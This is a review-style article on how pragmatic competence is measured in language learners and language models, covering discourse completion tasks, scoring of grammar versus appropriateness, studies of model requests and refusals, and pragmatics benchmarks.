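Here is an item written as an example: "You started work at a small company three weeks ago. Tomorrow afternoon you have a dentist's appointment, and somebody has to look after the front desk for two hours. Your manager, Ms Novak, is the only person free. You go to her office. What do you say to her?" The hearer has more power than the speaker, the two are acquaintances, and the request is a fairly large imposition.

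Answer A is "Cover the front desk from three to five tomorrow. I have a dentist's appointment." Answer B is "Excuse me, Ms Novak. I have appointment at dentist tomorrow. Do you think you could possibly to cover the desk for two hour? I can stay late on Friday for make up the time."

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | None | "Excuse me, Ms Novak" |
| Head act | "Cover the front desk from three to five tomorrow" | "Do you think you could possibly to cover the desk for two hour?" |
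| Directness | Direct (imperative) | Conventionally indirect (question about ability) |
| Softeners | None | "Do you think", "could", "possibly" |
| Supporting moves | A reason | A reason and an offer to make up the time |
| Grammatical errors | 0 | 5 |
| Grammar, out of 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Appropriateness, out of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The marks are illustrative, but they show why an answer needs two scores. An average would put A at 3 and B at 3.5, hiding most of what distinguishes them. To keep the scores separate, the person marking appropriateness must ignore any error that leaves the meaning and tone clear. Giving that person a corrected copy of B would help, because they can't mark it down for mistakes they never see. Not every study separates the two scores. Chen and colleagues describe a scale by Naoko Taguchi whose highest level of appropriateness requires "no or almost no grammatical and discourse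 errors". On that scale, B could not get full marks however tactful it was.

Answers with the same coding can get different appropriateness scores. Three softeners suit a request to a new manager for two hours of her time, but would sound sarcastic in a request to a sister to pass the salt. Someone who answered every item in the style of B would do well on the manager item without adapting to the situation. That would show pragmalinguistic competence but little sociopragmatic judgment. A fair test therefore needs items that call for bluntness as well as items that call for tact, and should measure how the answers change between them.

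### Do people say what they write?

Critics of the DCT doubt that people would say what they write in one. Beebe and Cummings (1996), in *Natural speech act data versus written questionnaire data*, compared refusals from eleven telephone calls with the same number of written ones. Ogiermann reports that the two sets contained similar components, though the written refusals were shorter, and that Beebe and Cummings considered DCTs accurate about the content of natural speech. They recommended combining the two methods because each has weaknesses.

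Golato (2003), in *Studying compliment responses*, was more critical. She found 50 responses to compliments in 31 hours of recorded German conversation, then wrote a DCT that recreated the same contexts and gave it to 20 people. Some people in the recordings ignored a compliment altogether, but nobody did on the questionnaire. People tend to fill in a blank line on a form, so a DCT is a poor way of finding out when they would keep quiet. Golato concluded that DCT answers indirectly reflect a person's whole previous experience with language, whereas recordings show how people organise a conversation as it happens. *Eliciting Refusals*, a small study, also found that refusals in role plays resembled recorded ones, while written DCT refusals were rather different.

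Other comparisons had mixed results. In one study, DCT answers were more direct and less polite than what students said to their academic advisers. In another, written requests for flight information were about as direct as real ones. Most of these studies used a single DCT item and few participants, so they provide little evidence about the method's main strength, a large number of answers across many situations. Some also compared different tasks. In one, DCT requests were bare compared with students' emails to lecturers, but the DCT participants hadn't been asked to write an email, so they had no reason to include a greeting and a sign-off.

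Defenders reply that DCTs are meant to collect the conventional forms that people consider suitable, under controlled conditions and without the accidents of a particular conversation. Ogiermann argues that if hundreds of speakers of one language choose a certain wording and hundreds of speakers of another choose a different strategy in the same situation, the DCT has shown a real difference between the languages. For that purpose, it matters little whether each participant would use those exact words in a real conversation. Researchers could not get the same data by recording natural speech, because they would need hundreds of people asking comparable favours of comparable acquaintances.

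This reply is convincing for comparisons between languages, but it implies that a DCT answer is partly evidence of knowledge. Anne Barron, whom Ogiermann quotes, wrote that a DCT makes people recall pragmatic information and "report rather than use it". The task still differs from a test of metapragmatic knowledge, because participants have to produce a suitable request but needn't be able to explain why it is suitable. A good written answer also doesn't show that the same person would be tactful when busy or annoyed.

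The format can also influence the strategies and wordings participants use. A working paper, *Effect of Rejoinders in Production Questionnaires*, accepts that written questionnaires are a very weak measure of turn-taking and notes that researchers believe them adequate for studying strategies and wordings. It asks whether this is true and calls for urgent validation. In later work by Johnston, Kasper and Ross, the rejoinder (the line after the gap) affected apologies more than other speech acts. If it showed that the hearer wasn't satisfied, participants played down their offence.

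### Whose norms, and whose judgment?

A separate dispute concerns the use of DCTs outside the West. *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, a thesis on Japanese and English, reports that Japanese speakers made more direct requests than Americans on a DCT, even though Japanese conversation is commonly described as vague and indirect. On a multiple-choice questionnaire, the Japanese speakers hinted more often than on the DCT, and both groups were more willing to forgo the request. Rose and Ono (1995), in *Eliciting Speech-Act Data in Japanese*, gave the two formats to two groups of 36 Japanese women at university and found significant differences in 11 of 12 situations. Again, the multiple-choice group hinted or opted out more often.

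Rose suggested that DCTs might be unsuitable in non-Western settings, but the format probably explains part of the result. People infer that silence is acceptable when it is a printed option, and that they should write something when they see a blank line. Eli Hinkel compared Americans with Chinese speakers of English and found the opposite pattern to that of Rose and Ono, with the Chinese speakers more direct on the multiple-choice questionnaire than on the DCT. Since multiple choice measures recognition and a DCT measures production, a gap between them doesn't show which is closer to ordinary Japanese speech, but it does mean that a conclusion about a whole culture can depend on the format of the questionnaire.

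People who score the answers also disagree. For *Exploring pragmatic competence in "New Italians"* (2026), four untrained native speakers rated voice messages in which 101 learners of Italian refused or cancelled something. They accepted many strategies but marked down messages that were incoherent or left it unclear whether the speaker was refusing. Their ratings therefore partly reflected clarity, which depends on grammar and organisation as well as social judgment.

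Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement between coders. In DCTs, most requests are conventionally indirect in every language studied. Suppose two coders each put 90% of requests in that category and 10% in one other category. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so agreeing on 88% is only a small improvement on chance. Cohen's kappa divides that improvement by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

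Training can help coders agree on what counts as a hint, but it can't settle whether a request is polite if the raters come from places with different manners. Averaging their ratings may give a score that none of them agrees with. Researchers usually take native speakers as the norm, but native speakers differ too. Jafari and Dowlatabadi discuss a proposal to judge English as an international language by more varied standards, and object that it offers no consistent way of scoring. Their own test relies on native speakers from the start. A workable compromise is to treat the native baseline as a range of answers for each situation, and to count a response as unusual only if it falls outside that range.

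The choice of baseline is even less obvious for language models, because they learn from text by both native and non-native writers. Chen and colleagues therefore kept four non-native speakers in their human comparison group of 42 students at a British university. Of the 38 native speakers, 37 knew a second language.

### When a model takes the test

A model has no relationships of its own with people such as a flatmate or a dentist, so the prompt must give it a role. The students in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project faced a similar difficulty when they had to answer as a professor, a waiter or a police officer. Ogiermann expects people in that position to fall back on stereotypes. A model told to be a 20-year-old student may do the same, and a different description of the student could change its answer. Researchers should therefore keep the role constant when they vary the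 hearer, or vary both and report the effect of each.

The prompt can also supply some of the social judgment that the test is meant to measure. In one of Chen and colleagues' situations, "you" agreed to lend your notes to a classmate's friend but forgot to turn up. Chen and colleagues tell ChatGPT to write the conversation as if you feel apologetic and the friend feels annoyed. Stating these emotions makes the answers easier to compare, but ChatGPT no longer has to infer that an apology is called for. It also has to write both sides of the conversation, so it chooses how forgiving the friend will be. Ogiermann notes that writing a whole dialogue takes some of the skills of a playwright. An ordinary DCT, with one blank turn and no stated emotion, leaves more of the social judgment to the model.

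#### Samples and participants

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, because software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely continuations. But a hundred answers from one model aren't like answers from a hundred people, because they all come from the same parameters, while people differ in upbringing, experience and temperament. The answers show how much that model's responses vary, but can't show how another model would respond. Assigning the model a hundred personas makes its answers more varied but doesn't create independent participants.

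Repeated sampling has limits even for a single model. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the model's average number of softeners across all situations of a certain kind. With *k* situations and *m* answers to each, the variance of the estimate is *B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*), where *B* is the variance between situations and *W* is the variance between answers to the same situation. Taking more answers per situation reduces only the second term. If *B* and *W* are both 1, twelve situations with one answer each give a variance of 0.167. Taking a hundred answers to each reduces it to 0.084, and no number of answers can bring it below 0.083. Adding twelve new situations to the original twelve, with one answer each, would also reduce it to 0.083.

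#### Items that the model may have seen

A model may have been trained on research about DCTs, which people who take one are unlikely to have read. Chen and colleagues gathered 212 situations from 36 papers published between 1984 and 2022, and research assistants reworded the 74 used in the study. Such papers often print typical answers alongside the situations and explain which strategies native speakers prefer. A model could reproduce one of these answers without applying any general sense of what is suitable.

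Rewording the published items may not be enough if the story stays recognisable. A better check is to write new situations with the same power, distance and imposition, and compare the model's answers on the two sets. Much better answers on the published set would suggest that the model had learned those items. Having learned the norms from examples is not the same problem, since people also learn manners that way.

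#### Habits of an assistant

Training a model as an assistant can affect how it answers. Asked what it would say to a flatmate, it may offer three versions, from least to most formal, add advice about tone, or write a letter when a sentence would do. The researcher then has to choose which part to code. Asking for only the words spoken solves most of this, although the model may still tend to be courteous. Comparing its answers across situations can partly allow for that tendency. If a model uses four softeners with a stranger and two with a friend, it is adjusting to social distance, even if people use two with a stranger and none with a friend. The next section examines whether models adjust in this way.

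Because assistants are trained to respond, the instructions should state that they may say nothing, just as a person can leave an item blank. Some models also reason in writing before they answer, which conflicts with the instruction to put down the first thing that comes to mind. A researcher interested in unprompted tact should test these models with and without that step where possible.

Length affects the counts because a longer answer has room for more reasons and offers. Chen and colleagues limited ChatGPT to six "sentences", which it interpreted as turns, because without a limit it tended to continue until the conversation drifted from the situation. The human participants saw the word "turns" and could write more or fewer than six. Giving both groups the same limit would be fairer, and so would coding the head act separately from the supporting moves. Dividing the number of softeners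 by the word count doesn't solve the problem, since a long explanation after a well-softened request would make the request look blunt.

A model is a better subject than a person in one respect, because it can answer each item in a new conversation with no memory of the others. This lets researchers use a design that Ogiermann considers impractical for people, in which the story stays the same and only the relationship changes. The model can't infer the purpose by comparing versions, although an oddly specific detail in a single version might still reveal it.

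### Can theories about people apply to models?

Some researchers object to comparing models with human speakers at all. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that Gricean pragmatics rests on assumptions about human speakers that don't suit systems built to predict text. In Grice's account, hearers work out what a speaker intends, and in Brown and Levinson's theory, people soften requests because they care about face. A model that writes "if it's not too much trouble" has no obvious self-esteem to protect and no favour to repay. Gvoždiak also thinks that treating a model as a stand-in for a human speaker encourages people to see it as more human than it is and draws attention away from how its users change the way they communicate.

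Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic pragmatics, especially the Rational Speech Act framework. In that framework, a speaker chooses an utterance by weighing how likely a listener is to understand it against the effort of saying it, and the listener reasons in turn about the speaker's choice. These are calculations over probabilities, so they are a more natural fit for a model.

For a DCT, however, the objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the coding scheme classifies wordings. "Cover the front desk" is an imperative whether or not its author intended anything. Readers can also judge whether it suits a message to a new manager without deciding what, if anything, its author was thinking. Gvoždiak describes a view that supports this reply, Reto Gubelmann's argument that utterances get their meaning from a community's practices and that the norms behind those practices leave traces in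 the training data that a model can learn. On this view, a model can follow or break a politeness norm without having face to lose.

The reply doesn't justify carrying over the explanation along with the comparison. Brown and Levinson attribute the greater care people take with a dean than with a classmate to the dean's power. A model might take more care because formal sentences often follow the word "dean" in its training text. Removing the title would help distinguish these explanations. If the item identifies the hearer only as the person who decides whether the speaker may stay on the course, a model that responds to power should still take care, while one that relies on the title should become more casual.

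## What do models say in discourse completion tasks?

Models word their requests and refusals much as people do, and raters have mostly found the wording appropriate. It is less clear whether models adjust their wording to the situation as well as people do, and few researchers have scored grammar separately from appropriateness. The discourse completion studies appeared in 2024 and 2025 and tested models that developers have since replaced. Research from 2026 covers related tasks, such as continuing a review or refusing a harmful request.

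### The wording of requests and refusals

Chen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They collected 148 ChatGPT conversations, two for each of their 74 situations, each in a new chat. Students wrote another 82. Of the situations, 20 called for requests, 13 for refusals, 9 for complaints, 8 for apologies, and the rest for other speech acts such as suggestions and compliments. Chen and colleagues compared the two sets of conversations on five pragmalinguistic features: range of vocabulary, range of sentence structures, links between clauses (such as contrast or cause), conventional expressions, and strategies.

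They coded the strategies in requests and refusals by hand and found few differences between ChatGPT and the students. The most common head act in requests was a question like "could you…", and its share differed by less than one percentage point. The share of reasons in requests differed by about three points. Reasons were the most common strategy in refusals, at 30% for ChatGPT and 27.6% for the students.

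The refusals differed more in tone. "I understand" appeared about once per conversation in ChatGPT's refusals but was not among the students' most frequent expressions. Per hundred refusal conversations, the students wrote "sorry" about 108 times, while ChatGPT wrote "sorry" 42 times and "I apologize" 27 times. Some of these differences may come from a few conversations, because there were only 39 refusal conversations and four of them contained 10 of ChatGPT's 17 expressions of gratitude. Chen and colleagues left open whether ChatGPT tends to be too understanding and grateful.

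The only significant difference reported in pragmalinguistic features was in the range of sentence structures, which was greater for ChatGPT. Range was the number of different structures in a conversation divided by the total number of structures. This measures variety, not correctness, so a conversation full of grammatical errors could score well. Short replies such as "Yeah" and "Okay" are normal in conversation, but they probably lower the score because they repeat the same simple structure.

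The more recent *A comparative study of pragmatic performance of internal modification in continuation tasks* (Cai and Ren, 2026) compared 40 online reviews continued by ChatGPT with 40 continued by Chinese learners of English. ChatGPT used more varied intensifiers (words like "absolutely") than the learners in positive reviews and handled hedges and understatement better in negative ones. It also changed its wording more between positive and negative reviews. But the learners were better at matching the emphasis of their punctuation to how strongly the reviewer felt.

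### How people rated the conversations

To measure sociopragmatic competence, Chen and colleagues gathered 354 student evaluations of conversations written by ChatGPT and by other students. The raters judged how well the speakers understood the context, whether their strategies were appropriate, and whether the conversation followed social norms and was suitably polite, direct and formal. Chen and colleagues reported a significant difference only in formality, where ChatGPT scored higher. They suggest that young people who text a lot may have become less practised at formal writing.

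In *Generative AI and L2 pragmatics*, a conference abstract on language teaching, Godwin-Jones cites this study as evidence that AI systems are much weaker in sociopragmatics than in pragmalinguistics. The ratings don't support that conclusion, since ChatGPT did not score significantly worse than the students on any of the six features. The ratings also don't prove that ChatGPT was equally good on the five features other than politeness, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. For politeness, one of the three statistical tests gave p = 0.04. With six features, at least one result that small would turn up by chance about a fifth of the time if the features were independent.

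The politeness scale could also have hidden a difference. Raters gave 3 for a proper level of politeness, 2 for more politeness than they expected and 1 for less. Too much politeness therefore always scored better than too little, even where it was the more serious mistake. This makes the average score a poor measure of whether a model is too polite, which is one of the main things researchers would want to know about an assistant.

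The prompts also specified which attitudes to show, such as feeling apologetic, which left the writer with less social judgment to make. The students received the same instruction, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but giving both groups part of the answer probably made their conversations more alike. The high ratings show that ChatGPT could express a stated attitude suitably, though they are weaker evidence that it could have worked out the attitude itself.

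Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, provide some evidence that such instructions matter. In one of their scenarios, Bob has given a presentation and asks John how it was. The text gives John's real opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts. Three versions also give his goal, which is to be informative, to make Bob feel good, or both, and a fourth gives no goal. People and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) wrote what the speaker would say, and 156 evaluators chose between a model's answer and a person's.

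The evaluators preferred the model's answer in 66% of comparisons. Their preference was strongest, at 72%, when the goal was to be informative, and weakest, at about 58%, when the prompt stated no goal. Models may benefit more than people from being told what to aim for. The evaluators may also have had less to judge the answers by when no goal was stated.

Zhao and Hawkins could not explain why evaluators preferred some answers to others, because neither vocabulary nor politeness strategies clearly distinguished the preferred answers. They suspected that evaluators sometimes disregarded the stated goal and chose whichever answer sounded nicer. If so, the preferences partly measure how pleasant an answer sounds rather than how appropriate it is.

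Chen and colleagues also asked their raters whether a person or ChatGPT had written each conversation. The raters labelled 81% of the human conversations as human, but only 50% of ChatGPT's. Chen and colleagues concluded that the raters couldn't tell the two apart, but in that case the percentages would have been about the same. The figures suggest that the raters had some success, and that ChatGPT's dialogues were less convincing even though their ratings for politeness and appropriateness were similar.

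### Do the answers change with the situation?

Chen and colleagues varied power and distance across their situations but pooled the results, so their averages can't show whether ChatGPT wrote differently to a professor than to a friend or used one courteous style for everyone.

Lee and Cook (2024), in *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction*, gave ChatGPT 144 DCTs that called for apologies, requests and refusals at different levels of power, distance and imposition. Greater imposition led to longer answers with more strategies, as politeness theory predicts. Answers to socially closer people were also longer. That is harder to interpret, because the theory predicts more care with strangers, but length is only a rough sign of care. A friend might get a longer answer because the speaker adds personal details.

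ChatGPT's apologies were much shorter than its requests and refusals and contained fewer strategies. Human raters rated the apologies significantly lower for appropriateness and politeness, while ratings for requests and refusals did not differ from each other. A short apology may leave out the explanation or offer of repair that the situation needs. If that explains the low ratings, ChatGPT's weakness was in judging how much an offence required, since it could write explanations and offers when making requests.

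*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) studied power in simulated conversations by giving models roles of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. It measured whether each speaker moved towards the other's habits in small features of style. For example, if pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words to another principal and 4% of a teacher's words to another teacher, a principal who uses closer to 4% with a teacher is adapting. In every model family except GPT, speakers of both high and low status adapted strongly. These models clearly respond to their conversation partner, but mutual adaptation is not evidence that they treat superiors with more care than subordinates.

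Zhao and Hawkins found that models also adapt their courtesy well to a stated goal. They showed evaluators two answers from the same source, one written for the goal in the scenario and one for a different goal. Evaluators chose the matching answer in about 66% of cases when people had written both, and in 75% when models had. The models were slightly better than people at reflecting how much the speaker had liked the performance.

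The models adapted their politeness strategies less well. Brown and Levinson distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and shows of interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing on people through hedges and indirectness. As the speaker's opinion of the performance improved, people used more positive politeness and less negative politeness. Models also used more positive politeness, but they kept hedging. Bob might wonder what was wrong with his talk if he heard "I would say it was quite a strong presentation" instead of "Awesome talk, Bob!"

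Zhao and Hawkins call this overuse of hedging "a fundamental misalignment", which seems too strong. The overall difference between people's and models' strategies was statistically significant but small, at 0.023 on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. Models also did the first round of annotation, which people then checked and corrected.

A multiple-choice version of the task showed a similar tendency. When the speaker's goal was to be informative about a poor performance, people often chose "It was bad", while models sometimes chose softer wording. Models also tended to pick the same option each time in a given situation, whereas people's choices varied. Giving the models different personas barely changed this.

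Sometimes it is appropriate to decline an offer that one means to accept. Iranian *taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which people insist on paying for things and initially decline offers. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested models on it with 450 role-play scenarios that resemble DCT items. In one, a boss who is getting coffee asks an employee whether he wants some, and the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee offers a company head a traditional tea from the employee's own culture, and the company head should accept because declining could seem disrespectful.

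Five models gave the expected kind of answer in only 34–42% of the scenarios that called for taarof, compared with 81.8% for native speakers of Persian. They did much better, at 76–93%, where taarof was out of place. A model that graciously accepted every offer would produce this kind of gap. Llama 3 did best of the five where taarof was expected. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of its answers as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. A general politeness score can therefore mislead, because an immediate "That's very kind, thank you!" is polite in many places but wrong when taarof is expected.

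### Refusing a guest and refusing a user

In a DCT, a model refuses as a character, such as a student who can't come to a party. Models also refuse as themselves when users ask for something their developers trained them not to provide. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) classified these refusals using categories from research on how people refuse. The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the models refused in 77% of cases. Another model, GPT-5.5, coded the refusals after the researchers had checked its coding against human annotators' coding.

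Ninety per cent of the refusals were explicit, with wording such as "I'm not going to help with this." None contained a hedge, and only 3% put an explanation before the refusal. The models gave ethical reasons in 70% of refusals, appealed to policies or guidelines in 6%, and gave no reason in 23%. They offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided safer information straight away in 39%.

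These results look very different from the refusals that Chen and colleagues collected, in which ChatGPT wrote lines like "I'm really sorry, but I won't be able to join you today." An invitation is a kindness, and the host may take a refusal as a sign that the guest doesn't like him. The guest therefore expresses regret and gives an excuse, to protect the friendship. A little vagueness does no great harm, because the host will usually understand and can ask again if he doesn't.

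A model that declines to explain how to hurt someone is enforcing its developer's limit, whether or not it mentions the policy. It has no friendship with the user to protect, and praising the idea first would be inappropriate. A hedge such as "I'm not sure I can help with that" could encourage the user to rephrase the request and try again. The model is more like a pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription than a friend who turns down a dinner invitation. Many people would accept a plain "no" from the pharmacist but be hurt by one from the friend.

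Li and colleagues did not ask people to respond to the same harmful requests, so these refusals can't be compared with those of native speakers. The raters in *Exploring pragmatic competence in “New Italians”* marked down unclear refusals, so explicitness isn't necessarily a fault even in ordinary refusals.

Models expressed the most sympathy, and criticised the user least, when refusing requests about suicide or self-harm, which suggests some adjustment to the person's likely state of mind. Even so, about 40% of those refusals described the request as wrong or harmful. Li and colleagues reasonably worry that this could make a distressed person feel more ashamed, but they did not test how users react.

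They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but that by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Such a large change in two years probably reflects how developers trained the models more than what the models were able to say. It also makes the earlier DCT results weak evidence of how newer models behave.

### Did anyone score grammar separately?

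To find a difference between grammatical and pragmatic competence, researchers must measure each separately in the same answers. The table shows how close the main studies came to doing this.

| Study | Measure of grammar | Measure of appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Variety of sentence structures | Ratings of six sociopragmatic features |
| Lee and Cook | Ratings of "language use" | Ratings of appropriateness and politeness |
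| Kasa (2025) | Accurate use of one Thai expression | Fit to the person and situation |
| Zhao and Hawkins | None | Choices between pairs of answers |
| Gohari Sadr and colleagues | None | Match with an expected response |
| Li and colleagues | None | None (counts of strategies and softeners) |

Lee and Cook's ratings come closest to separate scores for grammar and pragmatics, although "language use" may include more than grammar. ChatGPT's apologies received lower marks for language use, appropriateness and politeness. Lower marks for appropriateness alone would have suggested a gap between grammar and pragmatics. The apologies may have been worse in all three respects, but raters who dislike a short apology may also mark down its language, as can happen when one rater scores several aspects of a learner's role play.

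*A Comparison of Pragmatic Competence of ‘Mai-Pen-Rai’ between Learners of Thai, and ChatGPT* (Kasa, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and 25 international students learning Thai on the expression "mai-pen-rai", which means roughly "it's nothing" or "never mind". The DCT covered four of its functions: replying to thanks or an apology, refusing an offer, consoling someone and ending an argument. ChatGPT used the expression accurately in every scenario, but its answers lacked subtlety and did not adapt well to the relationship and the situation. The students improved after instruction, especially at refusing offers and ending arguments. They were also more inclined to combine strategies to give emotional support.

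A model with good grammar and weaker pragmatic competence would produce this pattern. But "mai-pen-rai" is a set phrase, so using it accurately requires little grammar. The students had also taken lessons in the skill that the DCT tested. A stronger test would have ChatGPT and native speakers respond to the same situations without telling them which expression to use, and would score the grammar of the whole answer.

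Current models make so few mistakes in English that their grammar scores might not vary much, in which case the scores couldn't show whether grammar and appropriateness rise and fall together. They could still reveal a gap between the two if a model wrote faultless sentences but fell well short of the native baseline for appropriateness. The taarof results look most like this, since even the best model fell far short of native speakers. But Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tested non-Iranians, who scored 42.3%, about the same as the best model. Those people presumably had ordinary social judgment but didn't know the custom. The models may also not have known it, or they may have known it and failed to apply it, and the scores can't distinguish the two.

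## What do pragmatics benchmarks measure?

Most pragmatics benchmarks are listener tasks, in which a model interprets an utterance instead of producing one. The model typically reads a short story or dialogue and picks one of several interpretations. The best models now match or exceed native speakers on some of these tests. None of the main benchmarks measures grammar separately, and most don't check whether a model knows the facts that an inference depends on. A low score may therefore come from weak pragmatic competence, poor command of the language or missing knowledge of those facts.

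### How an item is built

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave models seven tasks that Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues had designed for research on people. The tasks cover deceit, indirect requests, irony, breaches of Grice's maxims, metaphor, humour and the coherence of short texts, with 20 to 40 items each. In one item, Leslie sees Jane with a man and asks her over coffee the next day who he was. Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The model has to choose the reason for Jane's reply.

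| Option | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| "She does not want to discuss the topic that Leslie has raised." | The reader has inferred the intended meaning |
| "She thinks that it is the best latte in the town." | The reader has understood the words but missed the evasion |
| "The man who Leslie saw makes unbelievable lattes." | The reader has linked words from the question and the reply |
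| "A coffee break is not a good time to discuss men." | The reader has looked for a hidden meaning and found the wrong one |

Hu and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each option's number as the next token, rather than having it write an answer. They marked the item correct if the right number was the most probable. They also put the options in five different orders, because a model may give "1" or "3" a higher probability whichever option it labels.

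Hu and colleagues compared the models with 374 people. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to human accuracy on some tasks but chose the right punchline for only 55% of the jokes. When the larger models went wrong, they mostly picked the literal option. The researchers concluded that these models probably understood the sentences and missed only what the speaker meant. That conclusion doesn't extend to GPT-2, which performed at chance and may not have understood the story, or even the instruction to choose a number.

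Hu and colleagues also ran the test without the stories, leaving only the utterance and the question. People and models both lost the most accuracy on irony, since readers can tell that "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is sarcastic only if they know that the speaker's children are fighting in the back of the car. Accuracy fell less on indirect requests. Many of these have a conventional wording, so a good score on them may reflect pragmalinguistic competence more than attention to the situation.

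In the second test, Hu and colleagues scrambled the words of each item. The best models still did reasonably well on every task except metaphor. The tasks evidently require little grammar, which helps separate pragmatics from grammar. But the result also suggests that models can find some of the answers from word associations, without following who said what to whom.

### Tests made for people and early benchmarks

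In 2023, Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, a clinical test of pragmatic ability called APACS, which includes interviews, descriptions and stories. Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *MultiPragEval* that the model came close to human performance but had trouble with jokes and with metaphors about physical qualities. They also describe a comparison by Bojić and colleagues in which GPT-4 understood implicatures better than the human participants. Those participants were educated people from Serbia who weren't native English speakers, so GPT-4's advantage may have come from better English as well as better inference.

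Giving a language model a test made for people raises a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Clinicians can interpret a patient's score because they know how other people with similar scores behave in conversation. We have no such record for models, so a model's score on a page of metaphors may not predict much about how it would handle a job interview.

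Researchers also built much larger tests specifically for models. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) has 28,000 items in 14 tasks. The tasks cover implicature, presupposition (what a speaker takes for granted) and words such as "here" and "tomorrow", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. People generally outscored the models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

The answer key was more reliable for some tasks than for others. Sravanthi and colleagues measured how well it agreed with human evaluators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was at least 0.90 for two tasks on figurative language, but only 0.35 for judging what speakers in a dialogue had taken for granted. A model marked wrong on that task may have given an answer that a human evaluator would also give.

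Park and colleagues wrote 300 questions each in English, German, Korean and Chinese. Four fifths of them test Grice's maxims and the rest test literal meaning. On the English questions about the maxims, Claude 3 Opus scored 85% and GPT-4 75%. In one of these questions, Emily sees a pile of oranges in Charlie's kitchen and asks why there are so many. Charlie replies, "My uncle lives in Florida." The right answer is that his uncle sent the oranges, and the literal option is that he lives in Florida.

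To answer correctly, a reader must know that Florida is famous for oranges. The German version uses wine instead, and the speaker says that his uncle runs a winery, so the reader needs less outside knowledge. A model could score higher on this item in German than in English without being any better at taking hints in German.

### Do models match native speakers?

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. About three quarters are brief exchanges in which the model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no. For example, one speaker asks "Are you a morning person?" and the other answers "I'm more of a night owl." Another 165 items in each language are "constructed", or written for testing. The English ones come from the collection that Hu and colleagues used, and Cao and colleagues adapted them for Chinese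 readers by changing names, idioms and cultural references.

The remaining 60 items in each language come from longer dialogues in television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They test humour, irony and maxims, with 20 items each. Ten native speakers of each language answered these items, providing a baseline.

The best model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, averaged 97.5% on the constructed English items and 86.4% on those taken from dialogue. The 86.4% includes the brief exchanges, which have no native-speaker baseline. The table compares three of the models with native speakers on only the extended items.

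| Extended items | Native speakers | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 66.0% | 78.3% | 61.7% | 26.7% |
| English irony | 85.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 48.3% |
| English maxims | 79.0% | 86.7% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Chinese humour | 66.5% | 85.0% | 78.3% | 10.0% |
| Chinese irony | 90.0% | 95.0% | 78.3% | 35.0% |
| Chinese maxims | 91.0% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 23.3% |

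Gemini beat the native speakers in five of the six comparisons. Each comparison had 20 items, so one item is worth five percentage points. The sixth comparison was therefore effectively a tie, and some of the other gaps amount to one or two items. The averages are more reliable: Gemini scored 86.7% on the 60 English items, ten points above the native speakers, and 90.0% on the Chinese items, against their 82.5%. Cao and colleagues told the native speakers, ten individuals per language, to follow their first interpretation. A majority vote among them would probably have scored higher.

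For jokes, scoring above the baseline also means agreeing with the scriptwriters more often, which doesn't necessarily require understanding the conversations better. In one item, a man who has just broken up with his girlfriend asks what the bright side is. The right answer, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con," is the line from the original script. Someone who prefers "At least you two never moved in together" has a different sense of humour, not a pragmatic deficit. Native speakers disagreed with the scriptwriters about a third of the time, and Gemini chose the original endings more often than they did.

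All eight models did worse on the extended items than on constructed items of the same three kinds. Gemini's English average fell from 98.6% to 86.7%. Longer dialogues contain more to keep track of, and the native speakers' scores suggest that some of these items are ambiguous.

These results don't show the limit of what models can do, because stronger models than Gemini-3.5-Flash already exist. Cao and colleagues also switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning to keep it from interfering with their comparison of prompts. One prompt told models to think step by step, and another asked about the speaker's thoughts and intentions. Neither helped Gemini, though the second raised the eight models' average on extended items by about 4.6 points.

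### Reading too little or too much into a remark

When models misinterpret a remark, they often take it literally. In Cao and colleagues' study, literal readings made up 79% of the models' errors on the constructed English items and 66% on the Chinese ones. On the extended items, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of the native speakers' in all six comparisons. The difference was greatest for Chinese irony, at 76% against 15%, but the native speakers made only 20 errors there.

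The pattern mainly describes the weaker models, because they made most of the mistakes. Gemini made only 24 of the 726 errors on the extended English items and 18 of the 751 on the Chinese ones. Literal readings weren't its most common error in Chinese.

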